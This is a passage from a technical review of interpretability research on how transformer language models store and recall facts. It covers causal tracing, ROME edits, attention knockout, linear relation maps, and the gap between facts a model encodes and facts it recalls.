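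*Darkness Visible* (2026) suggests that a neuron can score highly by influencing the answer without storing the fact. It applied the scoring method to 20 prompts in a model that reads from left to right. The same eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers included cities, a planet and a chemical symbol. Switching off the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. These neurons pushed the model towards function words like "the", so switching them off made the factual answer, which attention had supplied, more likely. The test was small, and its results may not apply to BERT.

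Newer evidence also supports specialised neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B that respond to one person or place, including under acronyms, misspellings and names in other languages. Suppressing such a neuron made the model lose facts about that entity but not others, and activating it was often enough to make the model recall them. This worked for many entities but not all. Such a neuron seems to represent which entity the text is about, while the facts themselves, such as Merkel's mother tongue, could still be spread over many parameters in later layers.

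### A matrix as an associative memory

A fact can also be an association between two whole vectors, each spread over many neurons. The standard model of this is the linear associative memory, which dates from the 1970s. It stores a pair consisting of a key k₁ and a value v₁ as the matrix v₁k₁ᵀ, whose entries are the products of each number in v₁ with each number in k₁. To store a second pair, one adds a second matrix:

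W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

Multiplying W by a key reads the memory:

Wk₁ = v₁(k₁ · k₁) + v₂(k₂ · k₁)

Suppose that k₁ stands for Merkel and v₁ for German, while k₂ stands for Macron and v₂ for French. If k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0, 1), then k₁ · k₁ = 1 and k₂ · k₁ = 0, so reading with Merkel's key returns exactly v₁. But if k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which also has length one, then k₂ · k₁ = 0.6 and the result is

Wk₁ = v₁ + 0.6v₂

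The memory returns German plus 60% of French because the keys overlap. This is called interference, and it does not necessarily cause an error. If v₁ and v₂ have length one and are at right angles, German scores 1 and French scores 0.6, so German still has the higher score.

Choosing W differently removes the interference in this small example. The first column of W has to be v₁, since multiplying by (1, 0) picks out that column. The second column then has to be 1.25v₂ − 0.75v₁ for k₂ to return v₂. This W returns both values exactly, even though the keys overlap. In general, W is chosen to bring WK as close as possible to V, where the columns of K and V are all the stored keys and values. An exact solution is guaranteed only if the keys are linearly independent, so for a matrix that takes in vectors of 1,000 numbers, exact recall is guaranteed for at most 1,000 keys.

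### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this model to change facts in GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2. To find where to make the change, they first used causal tracing, the form of activation patching that corrupts a run with random noise. In one example, GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added noise only to the subject, "Space Needle", then restored the clean vector at one token and layer at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

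Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single vector at the last token of the subject after layer 15 brought back 8.7 of those points, which was a new finding. Restoring vectors near the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. When Meng and colleagues restored only the feed-forward contributions at the subject's last token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention contributions.

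Meng and colleagues also restored a vector in a low layer while keeping the later feed-forward outputs at that token corrupted. The restored vector then lost its effect, so it had been working through the feed-forward layers above it. Freezing the attention contributions instead did not weaken the vector's effect nearly as much. They inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model receive a representation of the subject and add facts about it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

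The division of labour between the early and late sites is less clear than the averages suggest. Niu and colleagues could not distinguish the two sites when they traced grammatical agreement, and they report that many individual facts do not show the separation either.

### The ROME edit, term by term

To test their account, Meng and colleagues changed the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, alters one matrix in one middle layer, the matrix that produces the feed-forward layer's output:

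W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris.

- **k\*** is the key for the subject. It is the list of neuron activations in the chosen layer at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name.
- **v\*** is the new value. An optimisation searches for a layer output that makes the model say "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the subject doesn't turn into something else.
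- **v\* − Wk\*** is the correction, the difference between the output that the edit needs and the one that the layer gives now.
- **C** records which directions the layer's keys usually take, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying k\* by C⁻¹ plays down the directions that the Space Needle's key shares with many others.
- **The denominator** is a single number that sets the size of the change. When W′ multiplies k\*, it cancels the same number on top, and the output is exactly v\*.

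For any other key k, the edit adds the correction multiplied by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*). Suppose we want to change the value for k₁ = (1, 0) from the earlier example without changing the value for k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Without C, k₂ would receive 60% of the correction. With these two keys, C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ, and C⁻¹k₁ is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with k₁ is 1 and with k₂ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so k₁ receives the full correction and k₂ receives none. A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so some interference remains, and C only keeps it small on average.

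The change is called rank-one because it is the product of one column vector and one row vector. It can alter every entry of the matrix, whereas an edit to a few knowledge neurons changes only those neurons' columns.

On a standard test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after a ROME edit. Ordinary further training of one layer reached 99.6%, so ROME's score alone is weak evidence that tracing had found the right place. Meng and colleagues put more weight on CounterFact, a harder set of false statements they had written. They report that ROME's edits carried over to other wordings without changing answers about other subjects, while competing methods did well on only one of these two measures. The same group's later method, MEMIT, inserts many facts at once by spreading the changes over several middle layers.

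### Why a successful edit does not locate the fact

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the strength of a layer's tracing effect for an individual fact hardly predicts how well an edit to that layer will work. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best where the effect is largest. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, but that choice was based on tracing results averaged over many facts, not on results for the fact being edited.

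How each method works helps explain the mismatch. A large tracing effect at layer 15 can come from earlier layers, as with any patch to the residual stream. Editing writes in a new vector, optimised to make the rest of the model produce the desired answer. This vector could outweigh the old fact without removing it. If so, an edit would work in many layers, including some that contributed little to the original answer.

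Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable would explain why edits work in several of them. But if an edit works wherever it is made, its success is not evidence that the fact is stored in any particular place. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) shows a related problem. The study applied ROME to several kinds of matrix in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. This was possible because any linear map can be treated as an associative memory, so the fact that ROME can be applied to a matrix does not show that training used the matrix to store facts.

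Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made a similar case for edits to activations. They developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given location and tried it at random locations. In their example, these edits could change the model's behaviour as effectively as adjusting the whole model. They concluded that a successful local edit provides "little to no evidence" that the location encodes the behaviour.

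Niu and colleagues accept that tracing and editing disagree, but they reject the conclusion that understanding a mechanism may not help in changing it. They argue that ROME fails to use its own finding, because tracing also implicates attention while the edit changes only a feed-forward matrix. Work on minimal computation paths proposes another explanation for the mismatch. How finely facts are localized may also matter. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons for each fact and reports better edits than methods that rely on causal tracing. By Wang and Veitch's argument, though, better edits would not prove that those neurons held the fact.

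### Edits that do not reach implied facts

An edit can make a model repeat a new statement without changing its answers about anything that follows from it. Niu and colleagues describe a test in which the unedited model gives Trinity College as Watts Humphrey's university. After an edit that changes this to Harvard, the model should answer that he went to university in Boston instead of Dublin. Earlier researchers had found that edits passed portability tests like this one about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for simple rewordings of the edited statement.

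Niu and colleagues added tests that need even less reasoning. They used ROME to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government". After another edit changed the person to see about a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, the model still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. ROME succeeded on 96 to 100% of the direct questions in their datasets, for both GPT-2 XL and a Llama model, but did much worse when they reversed the statement or used a synonym.

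The position of the edit may explain some of these failures. Suppose ROME edits the layer that processes Humphrey's name to change which university he attended, and someone then asks where the author of one of his books studied. The question doesn't include his name, so the model first has to identify the author. By then, the computation may be past the edited layer, and the model would have to retrieve the university from a later layer, which ROME didn't change.

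*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) tests this idea in models with a separate memory, where researchers can see which part the model reads for each fact. For each fact, the model read mostly from one part, with a weight of 0.93 to 0.98, and interfering with a different part left recall intact. The paper tested whether the model reads the same part when the fact is the second step of a longer question, because one edit changes both answers only if it does. Ordinary transformers have no such addressable memory, and their design doesn't force them to store each fact only once.

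### How many facts fit into the weights

Trained models store facts in far fewer parameters than they would need with one neuron per fact. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined, each neuron has a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each, so storing one fact per neuron would use 2,048 parameters per fact and limit the model to at most 65,536 facts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers of different sizes on synthetic facts and found that they stored roughly 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A fact with 50,000 possible answers takes about 16 bits to store, or eight parameters at that rate, so using one neuron for it would take about 250 times as many parameters as necessary.

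Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, showed how such efficiency is possible. A matrix with d rows and d columns can store only d associations if all keys are at right angles to each other, but it can store close to d², its number of parameters, if the keys and values are random vectors of length one. The matrix is then a superposition, a sum of many more associations than it has dimensions, all stored in the same entries.

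A rough calculation shows that the stored facts interfere with each other only slightly. Two random unit vectors of 1,000 numbers typically have a dot product of about 0.03, positive or negative. When the model reads one fact, every other fact changes the score of a given wrong answer by the product of two such dot products, about 0.001. Since the signs vary, 10,000 of these changes add up to only about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, while the right answer scores about 1. The output is noisy, but the model only has to rank the right answer first. With more wrong answers, one is more likely to get an unusually high score by chance, which is why the capacity falls slightly short of d².

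Nichani and colleagues proved a similar result for a feed-forward layer with its nonlinear function, and the networks they trained on such associations scaled as predicted. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in a synthetic recall task if it has either enough feed-forward parameters or enough attention parameters. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't require a model to store facts in its feed-forward layers.

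Their construction still needed many more parameters than trained networks do, and it assumed evenly spread vectors, whereas those in real models are clustered. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*. In their design, part of the layer converts each key into a short code for the answer, and a final matrix expands the code into a full vector. This design needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier construction, and its requirements grew with the number of facts as they do in trained layers. They also found that packing more facts into a layer makes it harder for the rest of the transformer to use them.

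Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, traced this difficulty to the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of its closest rival. In the example with Merkel and Macron, the margin is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A layer has stored its facts once every margin is above zero. But the attention heads pass on a slightly distorted key, which is enough to put a rival ahead when the margin is very small. In Garcia and colleagues' experiments, a transformer given a layer that had already stored all its facts could not answer reliably until the margins were clearly above zero.

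These constructions show that a feed-forward layer can store facts efficiently in superposition, but they don't show that trained models use the same arrangement. They also make it possible to edit facts by replacing the entire layer with one containing new facts. When Dugan and colleagues did this in a one-layer transformer, the prediction error on other words rose by only about 3%. When they changed a tenth of the facts, this approach scored about twice as well as ROME, MEMIT and a newer method. However, the layer in that small transformer had been built to hold little besides facts. A layer in a large language model also handles grammar and many other things, so nobody could simply replace it.

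### The attempt to read athletes' sports neuron by neuron

Superposition makes it hard to follow a fact through individual neurons. In their 2023 project *Fact Finding*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to do so for a simple kind of fact, the sport that a famous athlete plays. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised version of the process they had in mind. An attention head copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The first matrix of a feed-forward layer detects that both names are present and activates a neuron for Michael Jordan. The second matrix then adds "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" to the residual stream.

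Nanda and colleagues narrowed the lookup down to the early feed-forward layers at the last token of the athlete's name, but could not break it down further into neurons with separate, understandable functions. Many neurons contributed to retrieving each athlete's sport, and each neuron also responded to many other names. It was also unclear whether there were any intermediate steps to discover. In Hinton's family trees, a unit for generation helped with many triples, but nothing about the words "Michael" and "Jordan" implies basketball. Organising arbitrary pairs in a way that people can follow does little to help a network memorise them.

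Beckmann points out that superposition doesn't rule out this mechanism. A matrix can link the direction for Michael Jordan to the direction for basketball even if neither lines up with a neuron. To see the link, researchers would first have to find the directions, for example with transcoders, and then examine the weights between them.

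## How a fact is recalled while the model reads a prompt

To complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a model has to bring information about both the name and the relation to the last token, "is". Geva and colleagues traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J do this and described three steps:

1. **Enrichment.** In the early layers, mainly the feed-forward parts add attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token, "Merkel".
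2. **Relation.** Attention heads carry information about the relation, "mother tongue", to "is".
3. **Extraction.** In higher layers, attention heads at "is" use the relation to fetch "German" from the vector at "Merkel".

### Blocking attention to the last token

The evidence for the order of these steps comes from an intervention called attention knockout. To block attention from "is" to "Merkel" in a layer, researchers set the attention score for that pair to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Information blocked in one layer could still cross in the next, so Geva and colleagues blocked all heads in several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. They measured how much the probability of the right answer fell.

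Blocking the subject's tokens lowered the probability most in the middle and upper layers, by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it most in earlier layers, by 35 to 45%. The prompt's last token therefore takes in the relation before it takes in the subject. In a finer test on GPT-2, the last token could attend to only one of the subject's tokens. The prediction usually survived if this was the subject's final token, but typically lost 50 to 100% of its probability if it was an earlier one.

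The size of these drops is partly an artefact. Models like GPT-2 rely on attention to the first token of a prompt, whatever that token is, so blocking that attention impairs them by itself. When Geva and colleagues left it intact, blocking the subject caused a drop of at most 40% instead of 60%, and blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J caused a drop of less than 5% instead of about 20%. The two peaks remained, in the same order.

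### What the subject's vector contains

Applying the logit lens at "Merkel" can show what information is available there to the prompt's last token. Geva and colleagues used it to list the 50 highest-scoring words at the subject's last token in each layer, then counted how many also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For the hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2's list included "Jr", "Sr" and "era" at layer 25, and "hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers" at layer 35. Across all subjects, the share of related words rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. The average of the subject's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

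Most of this increase depends on feed-forward layers. Zeroing their output at the subject's last token in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing the attention output reduced it by less than 30%. However, the measure counts words related to the subject, even if they don't reflect facts about it. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, contained "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

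Next, Geva and colleagues looked at what attention adds to the last token. They counted an extraction whenever the top word in a layer's attention output was the answer the model eventually gave. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for the feed-forward output. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were not simply copying the most prominent word. Extraction also depended on enrichment, as extractions fell by up to half when the heads received the subject's vectors from early layers instead of the current ones.

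Attention heads may store some of the knowledge themselves. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's value and output matrices linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. One head contained hundreds of such associations, including "Finland" with "Finnish" and "Illinois" with "Chicago". The percentages are approximate because this analysis applied the matrices to plain token vectors, whereas heads normally read enriched ones. They are still evidence against the view that feed-forward layers hold all the facts.

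### A linear map for each relation

The steps so far describe where information moves, but not what calculation turns the vector for Merkel into one for German. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for many relations a single linear map gives nearly the same result:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the vector at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and o is the last-layer vector that the model decodes into the answer. The matrix W and the vector b are specific to the relation, so the same pair would be used to find any person's mother tongue. The idea comes from a 2001 method by Alberto Paccanaro and Hinton, which represented each relation as a matrix.

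To estimate W, Hernandez and colleagues fixed the wording of the relation and treated everything the model computes between s and o as one function F. If s and o were single numbers, W would be the slope of F at some known subject s₀, and b would be F(s₀) − Ws₀. For example, if F(2) = 5 and the slope there is 1.5, then b is 2. The estimate for a subject at s = 4 is then 1.5 × 4 + 2 = 8. Because s and o are vectors, the slope is a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in o changes as one number in s changes. They averaged W and b over eight subjects. The slopes were too small, which they attribute to the model's normalisation steps, so they multiplied W by a constant (2.25 in GPT-J).

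They tested the maps on 47 relations, including facts, common sense, word forms and stereotypes, and measured how often the map and the full model chose the same first token for a new subject. The two agreed on more than half of the subjects for 48% of the relations. A linear regression fitted to eight examples did worse. So did the original method when applied to the subject's input vector, which again shows that the map depends on what the early layers add.

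The maps also work in reverse. Suppose the model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", and the researcher wants "guitar". The required change to the subject's vector is

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

where o′ is the output vector for a guitarist such as Cat Stevens. (In practice the researchers used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of W.) For the relations where they compared the two layer by layer, this edit worked about as well as replacing the whole vector for Davis with the one for Stevens. The map therefore picks out directions that affect the answer, which a regression that merely predicted well might not do.

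The linear map fails badly for some relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched more than 6% of its answers. The methods did worst mostly on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in one layer. Even where the map works, it approximates many layers with one matrix and does not show which components compute the answer.

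### Weak signals that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied the components one at a time. The residual stream is a sum, and the step from its final vector to the word scores, or logits, is almost linear, so researchers can calculate each component's contribution to the score of "German" separately. They can also split a head's contribution into the part that comes from the subject and the part that comes from the relation.

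Chughtai and colleagues applied this to 106 handwritten prompts, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, and found four kinds of contribution at the last token:

- **Subject heads** read the subject and promote facts about it, whether or not they fit the question. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still promoted "basketball".
- **Relation heads** read the relation and promote many answers of the right type, such as a range of sports, whoever the subject is.
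- **Mixed heads** read both.
- **Feed-forward layers** also promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

The following tally for the Merkel prompt, with invented numbers, shows how these can combine.

| Contribution to the logit | German | French | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
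| Feed-forward layers | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **6.8** | **5.0** | **3.3** |

The subject heads alone would produce "Berlin", and either the relation heads or the feed-forward layers alone would produce "French". The mixed heads alone slightly favour "German", which would get a probability of 43% if these were the only three words. Adding all four contributions raises that to 84%. "German" ranks first because it is the only one of the three that is both related to Merkel and a language.

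The model's actual rankings show traces of the same process. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", it ranked France first, followed by Belgium, which fits only the relation, and Paris, which fits only the subject. Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the score. Removing any one group's direct contribution increased the error measure for every relation tested, by between 11% and 714%. The dataset is small, and the boundary between types of head is somewhat arbitrary, as Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge.

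Most of the selection of relevant facts seems to happen when the heads' contributions are added together, after the heads have fetched relevant and irrelevant facts alike. This changes Geva and colleagues' account of extraction, in which the relation determines what the last token fetches from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of subject heads whose attention depended on the relation in an understandable way, and all of them were concerned with countries.

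Larger models may use a more elaborate mechanism. In Pythia-6.9b, one head attended only to the relation's words but still promoted basketball for Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, because information about the player had already moved to those words. When the researchers blocked that movement, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player. In the Merkel prompt, the relation comes before the subject, so information about the subject can't move to the relation's words.

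### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

If a model scores each possible answer by adding up several contributions, a statement in the prompt can raise the score of a wrong answer. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied this in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, using prompts that first assert something like "The capital of Poland is London" and then ask for the capital of Poland. They paired 248 countries and territories with each other's capitals, which gave 62,992 prompts, and counted how often a model gave the stored answer (Warsaw) or the one in the prompt (London).

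The model's answer depended heavily on how often the names appeared in its training data, which Yu and colleagues could count because the Pythia models' data is public. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model answered with its real capital instead of the one in the false statement. A common city in the false statement, such as Beijing, was also less likely to replace the stored answer than a rare one, such as Palikir. Larger models relied more on stored answers, first for the most common countries and then, as size increased, for rarer ones, but the largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters.

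Yu and colleagues then calculated which of the two cities each attention head promoted. In Pythia-1.4b, one of the 384 heads stood out for promoting the stored capital. When they multiplied its value vectors by −0.7, the model gave the city in the prompt in 86.2% of cases, up from 26%, and the stored capital in 4%, down from 43%. The negative factor makes the head suppress the stored answer rather than just switching the head off. The result therefore shows that this head can determine which city the model gives, but it overstates how much the head normally contributes.

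Strengthening the same head had a much weaker effect, raising stored answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers may have to change as well. The head also does not seem to represent a general preference for stored answers. Its matrices mostly promote geographical words, and applying the same setting to the varied facts in CounterFact made both kinds of answer less frequent and invalid answers more frequent.

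Even when the model outputs a different answer, the subject's vector can still contain the fact. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that each stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had the model complete the sentence a third time. The true answer was the model's top choice only 2% of the time. But when they applied the linear map for the relation to the vector at the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first in 54% of cases and was among the top three in 71%.

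### Which layers a fact needs

The studies above mostly average over many prompts or examine the last token. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) investigates which layers must process the subject for the model to recall one particular fact. It uses Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each with 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly with a single token.

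Their first operation, **lock**, finds the layer after which the subject needs no more processing. It takes the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and reuses them unchanged in all higher layers, while the model processes the rest of the prompt as usual. The attribute is complete at the earliest layer where the subject can be locked and the model still answers "German".

The second operation, **isolate**, tests whether all the layers before that point are necessary. It needs a second prompt with a subject of the same type and length, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". The vectors for Merkel pass only through a chosen set of layers, and each chosen layer receives the output of the previous chosen one. In every skipped layer, the subject's positions hold the vectors for Gates, so any information about the subject that other tokens receive from that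 layer is about Gates.

A search then builds the path, skipping as many layers as it can at each step. In Hochman and colleagues' illustration, the attribute is complete after layer 9. Sending Merkel's input vectors straight to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so that jump is too long. Sending them to layer 4 works, and from there the search can jump to layer 8. The resulting path is minimal, meaning that dropping any of its layers would lose the answer.

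| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer at which the attribute is complete | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Cases with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Nearly all facts needed several layers, which is evidence against a single storage layer for each fact. However, "non-contiguous" describes Qwen much better than Llama, where two thirds of the paths skipped no layers. Hochman and colleagues found the alternative paths by letting the search continue beyond the layer where the attribute was first complete. These paths were longer and skipped more layers. In about a third of the prompts, the beginning of the first path could be joined to the end of the alternative one. This redundancy may also help explain why the best layer to edit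 is often not the one where tracing locates the fact.

Hochman and colleagues caution that the model may not use the alternative paths in an undisturbed run, and that these paths could be left over from training. The result also depends on filling the skipped layers with activations for Gates. When the researchers used Merkel's own earlier vectors instead, the alternative paths stayed about as long but ended three to four layers later on average. The search was not exhaustive, so there may be more working paths than it found.

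### How much of the three-step account holds up

Enrichment is the best-supported of the three steps. In both newer models, the early layers prepare the subject's vectors, and the rest of the model depends on them. When Hochman and colleagues replaced these vectors with those of another subject immediately after the path was complete, the model failed to answer correctly in more than 99% of cases. Later layers must therefore still read from the subject, as in the three-step account.

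Enrichment and extraction are less sharply separated than in that account. Supplying the higher layers with the subject's completed vectors, while the layers below had another subject's vectors, was not enough to recall the fact for 44.5% of the prompts in Llama and 56.05% in Qwen. About half of Llama's paths also needed at least one layer to pass information about the subject to later tokens along the way. Some extraction apparently begins while the subject's vectors are still changing.

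These results also do not show that the model loads many attributes before it selects one. Most of the prompts name the relation first, as the Merkel prompt does, so the layers at "Merkel" could be retrieving only her mother tongue. The evidence that the model loads many attributes is still the lists of related words from GPT-2 and GPT-J.

The role of feed-forward layers in enrichment may depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early feed-forward layers matter most in GPT-type models, but attention matters more in Qwen-type ones. Hochman and colleagues cannot settle this because they keep or skip whole layers, each of which contains both attention and feed-forward components.

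They also changed only the subject's vectors, so the finding that the relation reaches the last token first still depends on the knockout experiments in the two older models. The relation's effect at the last token is less certain. In Chughtai and colleagues' prompts, it mostly raised the scores of all answers of the right type and seldom directed attention to one attribute. When a model sums weak signals like these, no single one has to rank the right answer first, which could also explain why Geva and colleagues found no extraction by attention for roughly one third of GPT-2's correct answers.

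## Why a stored fact may fail to surface

A model that gets a fact wrong may never have stored it, or may have stored it and failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two cases in 13 models. In GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, among the strongest models they tested, failed retrieval was much more common. These models had encoded 95 to 98% of the test facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them directly. They still failed on 11 to 12% when they could reason in writing before answering.

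### Inferring storage from behaviour

Most of these models are closed, so Calderon and colleagues inferred what was stored from the models' answers. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and let it continue. In a second version, a question replaced the last sentence. The model answered each version eight times. They counted a fact as encoded if more than half of the answers to at least one version were right. They turned off written reasoning during this test, because a model could use it to work out the answer from other facts.

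The rule for recall is stricter. Without the article's text, the model has to answer four questions, two about the club and two about the band, and more than half of its answers to each must be right. This stricter rule explains part of the gap. If a model could answer each question for 92% of the facts, and its failures were unrelated, it would pass all four for only about 72% of the facts (0.92⁴). But the rule does not explain the whole gap. Even when the questions ran in the same order as the article, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded.

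Passing the encoding test shows that the model can produce the answer after a passage it probably saw in training. It doesn't show where or in what form the fact is stored, and a model that had memorised the sentence as a string of words would also pass. The passage also narrows down the possible answers, so some correct continuations could be guesses, even though Calderon and colleagues rejected facts that looked easy to guess. A model that fails the test may still have stored the fact, since it might have produced the answer after a different passage.

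Facts from rarely visited pages were much harder for the models to recall, although the models had encoded nearly as many of them. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those. For the least visited fifth, it had encoded 94.5% of the facts and directly recalled 63.3% of those. Larger models encode more facts but do not necessarily recall them more easily. In Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while a growing share of the errors came from failed recall.

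Chughtai and colleagues found that models recall a fact by adding up many weak signals. If this is how recall works, a short question about a rare fact may supply too few signals, leaving the right answer ranked just below a more common one. A passage could help by supplying more.

### Right answers that a model never produces

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared what three open-weight models produce with what a probe can read from their activations. They measured knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks possible answers:

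K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

One question in the study asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 produced "BMW" with a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" with 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" with almost zero. These probabilities rank the right answer above the wrong one in only three pairs, so K is 3/8. A linear probe that read the model's activations for the question together with each answer ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones, so its K is 1.

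Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on one set of questions and tested it on about 1,700 others, which asked about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Among the output scores, asking the model whether a given answer was true always worked better than using the probability that it would produce the answer.

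For 56% of the questions, none of 1,000 sampled answers was right. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions. Some of these cases could be luck, but a random score would rank the added answer first among 100 different candidates only 1% of the time. The probe can't simply have been detecting which answers the model was likely to produce, because the model was very unlikely to produce these.

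Still, the probe had an advantage that the model lacks when it answers a question, because the right answer was already in the input and the early layers could retrieve facts about it. For instance, "Volvo Buses" might lead them to retrieve the company's products, including the B58. In that case, the weights must contain information that connects the question to the answer, but the question alone may not be enough to retrieve it. The study also covers only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, because drawing 1,000 samples per question made larger models impractical.

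### Errors at the first token

Once a model has written a wrong first token, such as "BMW", the rest of its answer has to follow from that token. To test how many errors begin this way, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. In 16 open-weight models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. A random first token made every model less accurate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer beginnings combined.

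The first token could simply be a hint. Anyone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. To test this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, then tried each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They chose pairs in which the model had considered the two tokens about equally likely, and used only questions where the right token was not among the model's leading candidates. In the four models they tested, either token usually changed the answer. But the models continued the right token more confidently than the wrong one in 60 to 67% of cases, where 50% would be chance.

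So the models had some information about the right answer beyond the hint, though the effect is modest. They could seldom use that information without help. When Llama 3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters, it usually continued from its own wrong character more confidently than from the right one.

### Two-step questions

Some questions require a model to recall one fact before it can look up another. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced these steps in six models. They removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as those where it gave the same answer when the prompt was only "The spouse of Imagine is". They used Patchscopes to look for Lennon in the vector at "Imagine" and for Ono in the vector at the last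 token.

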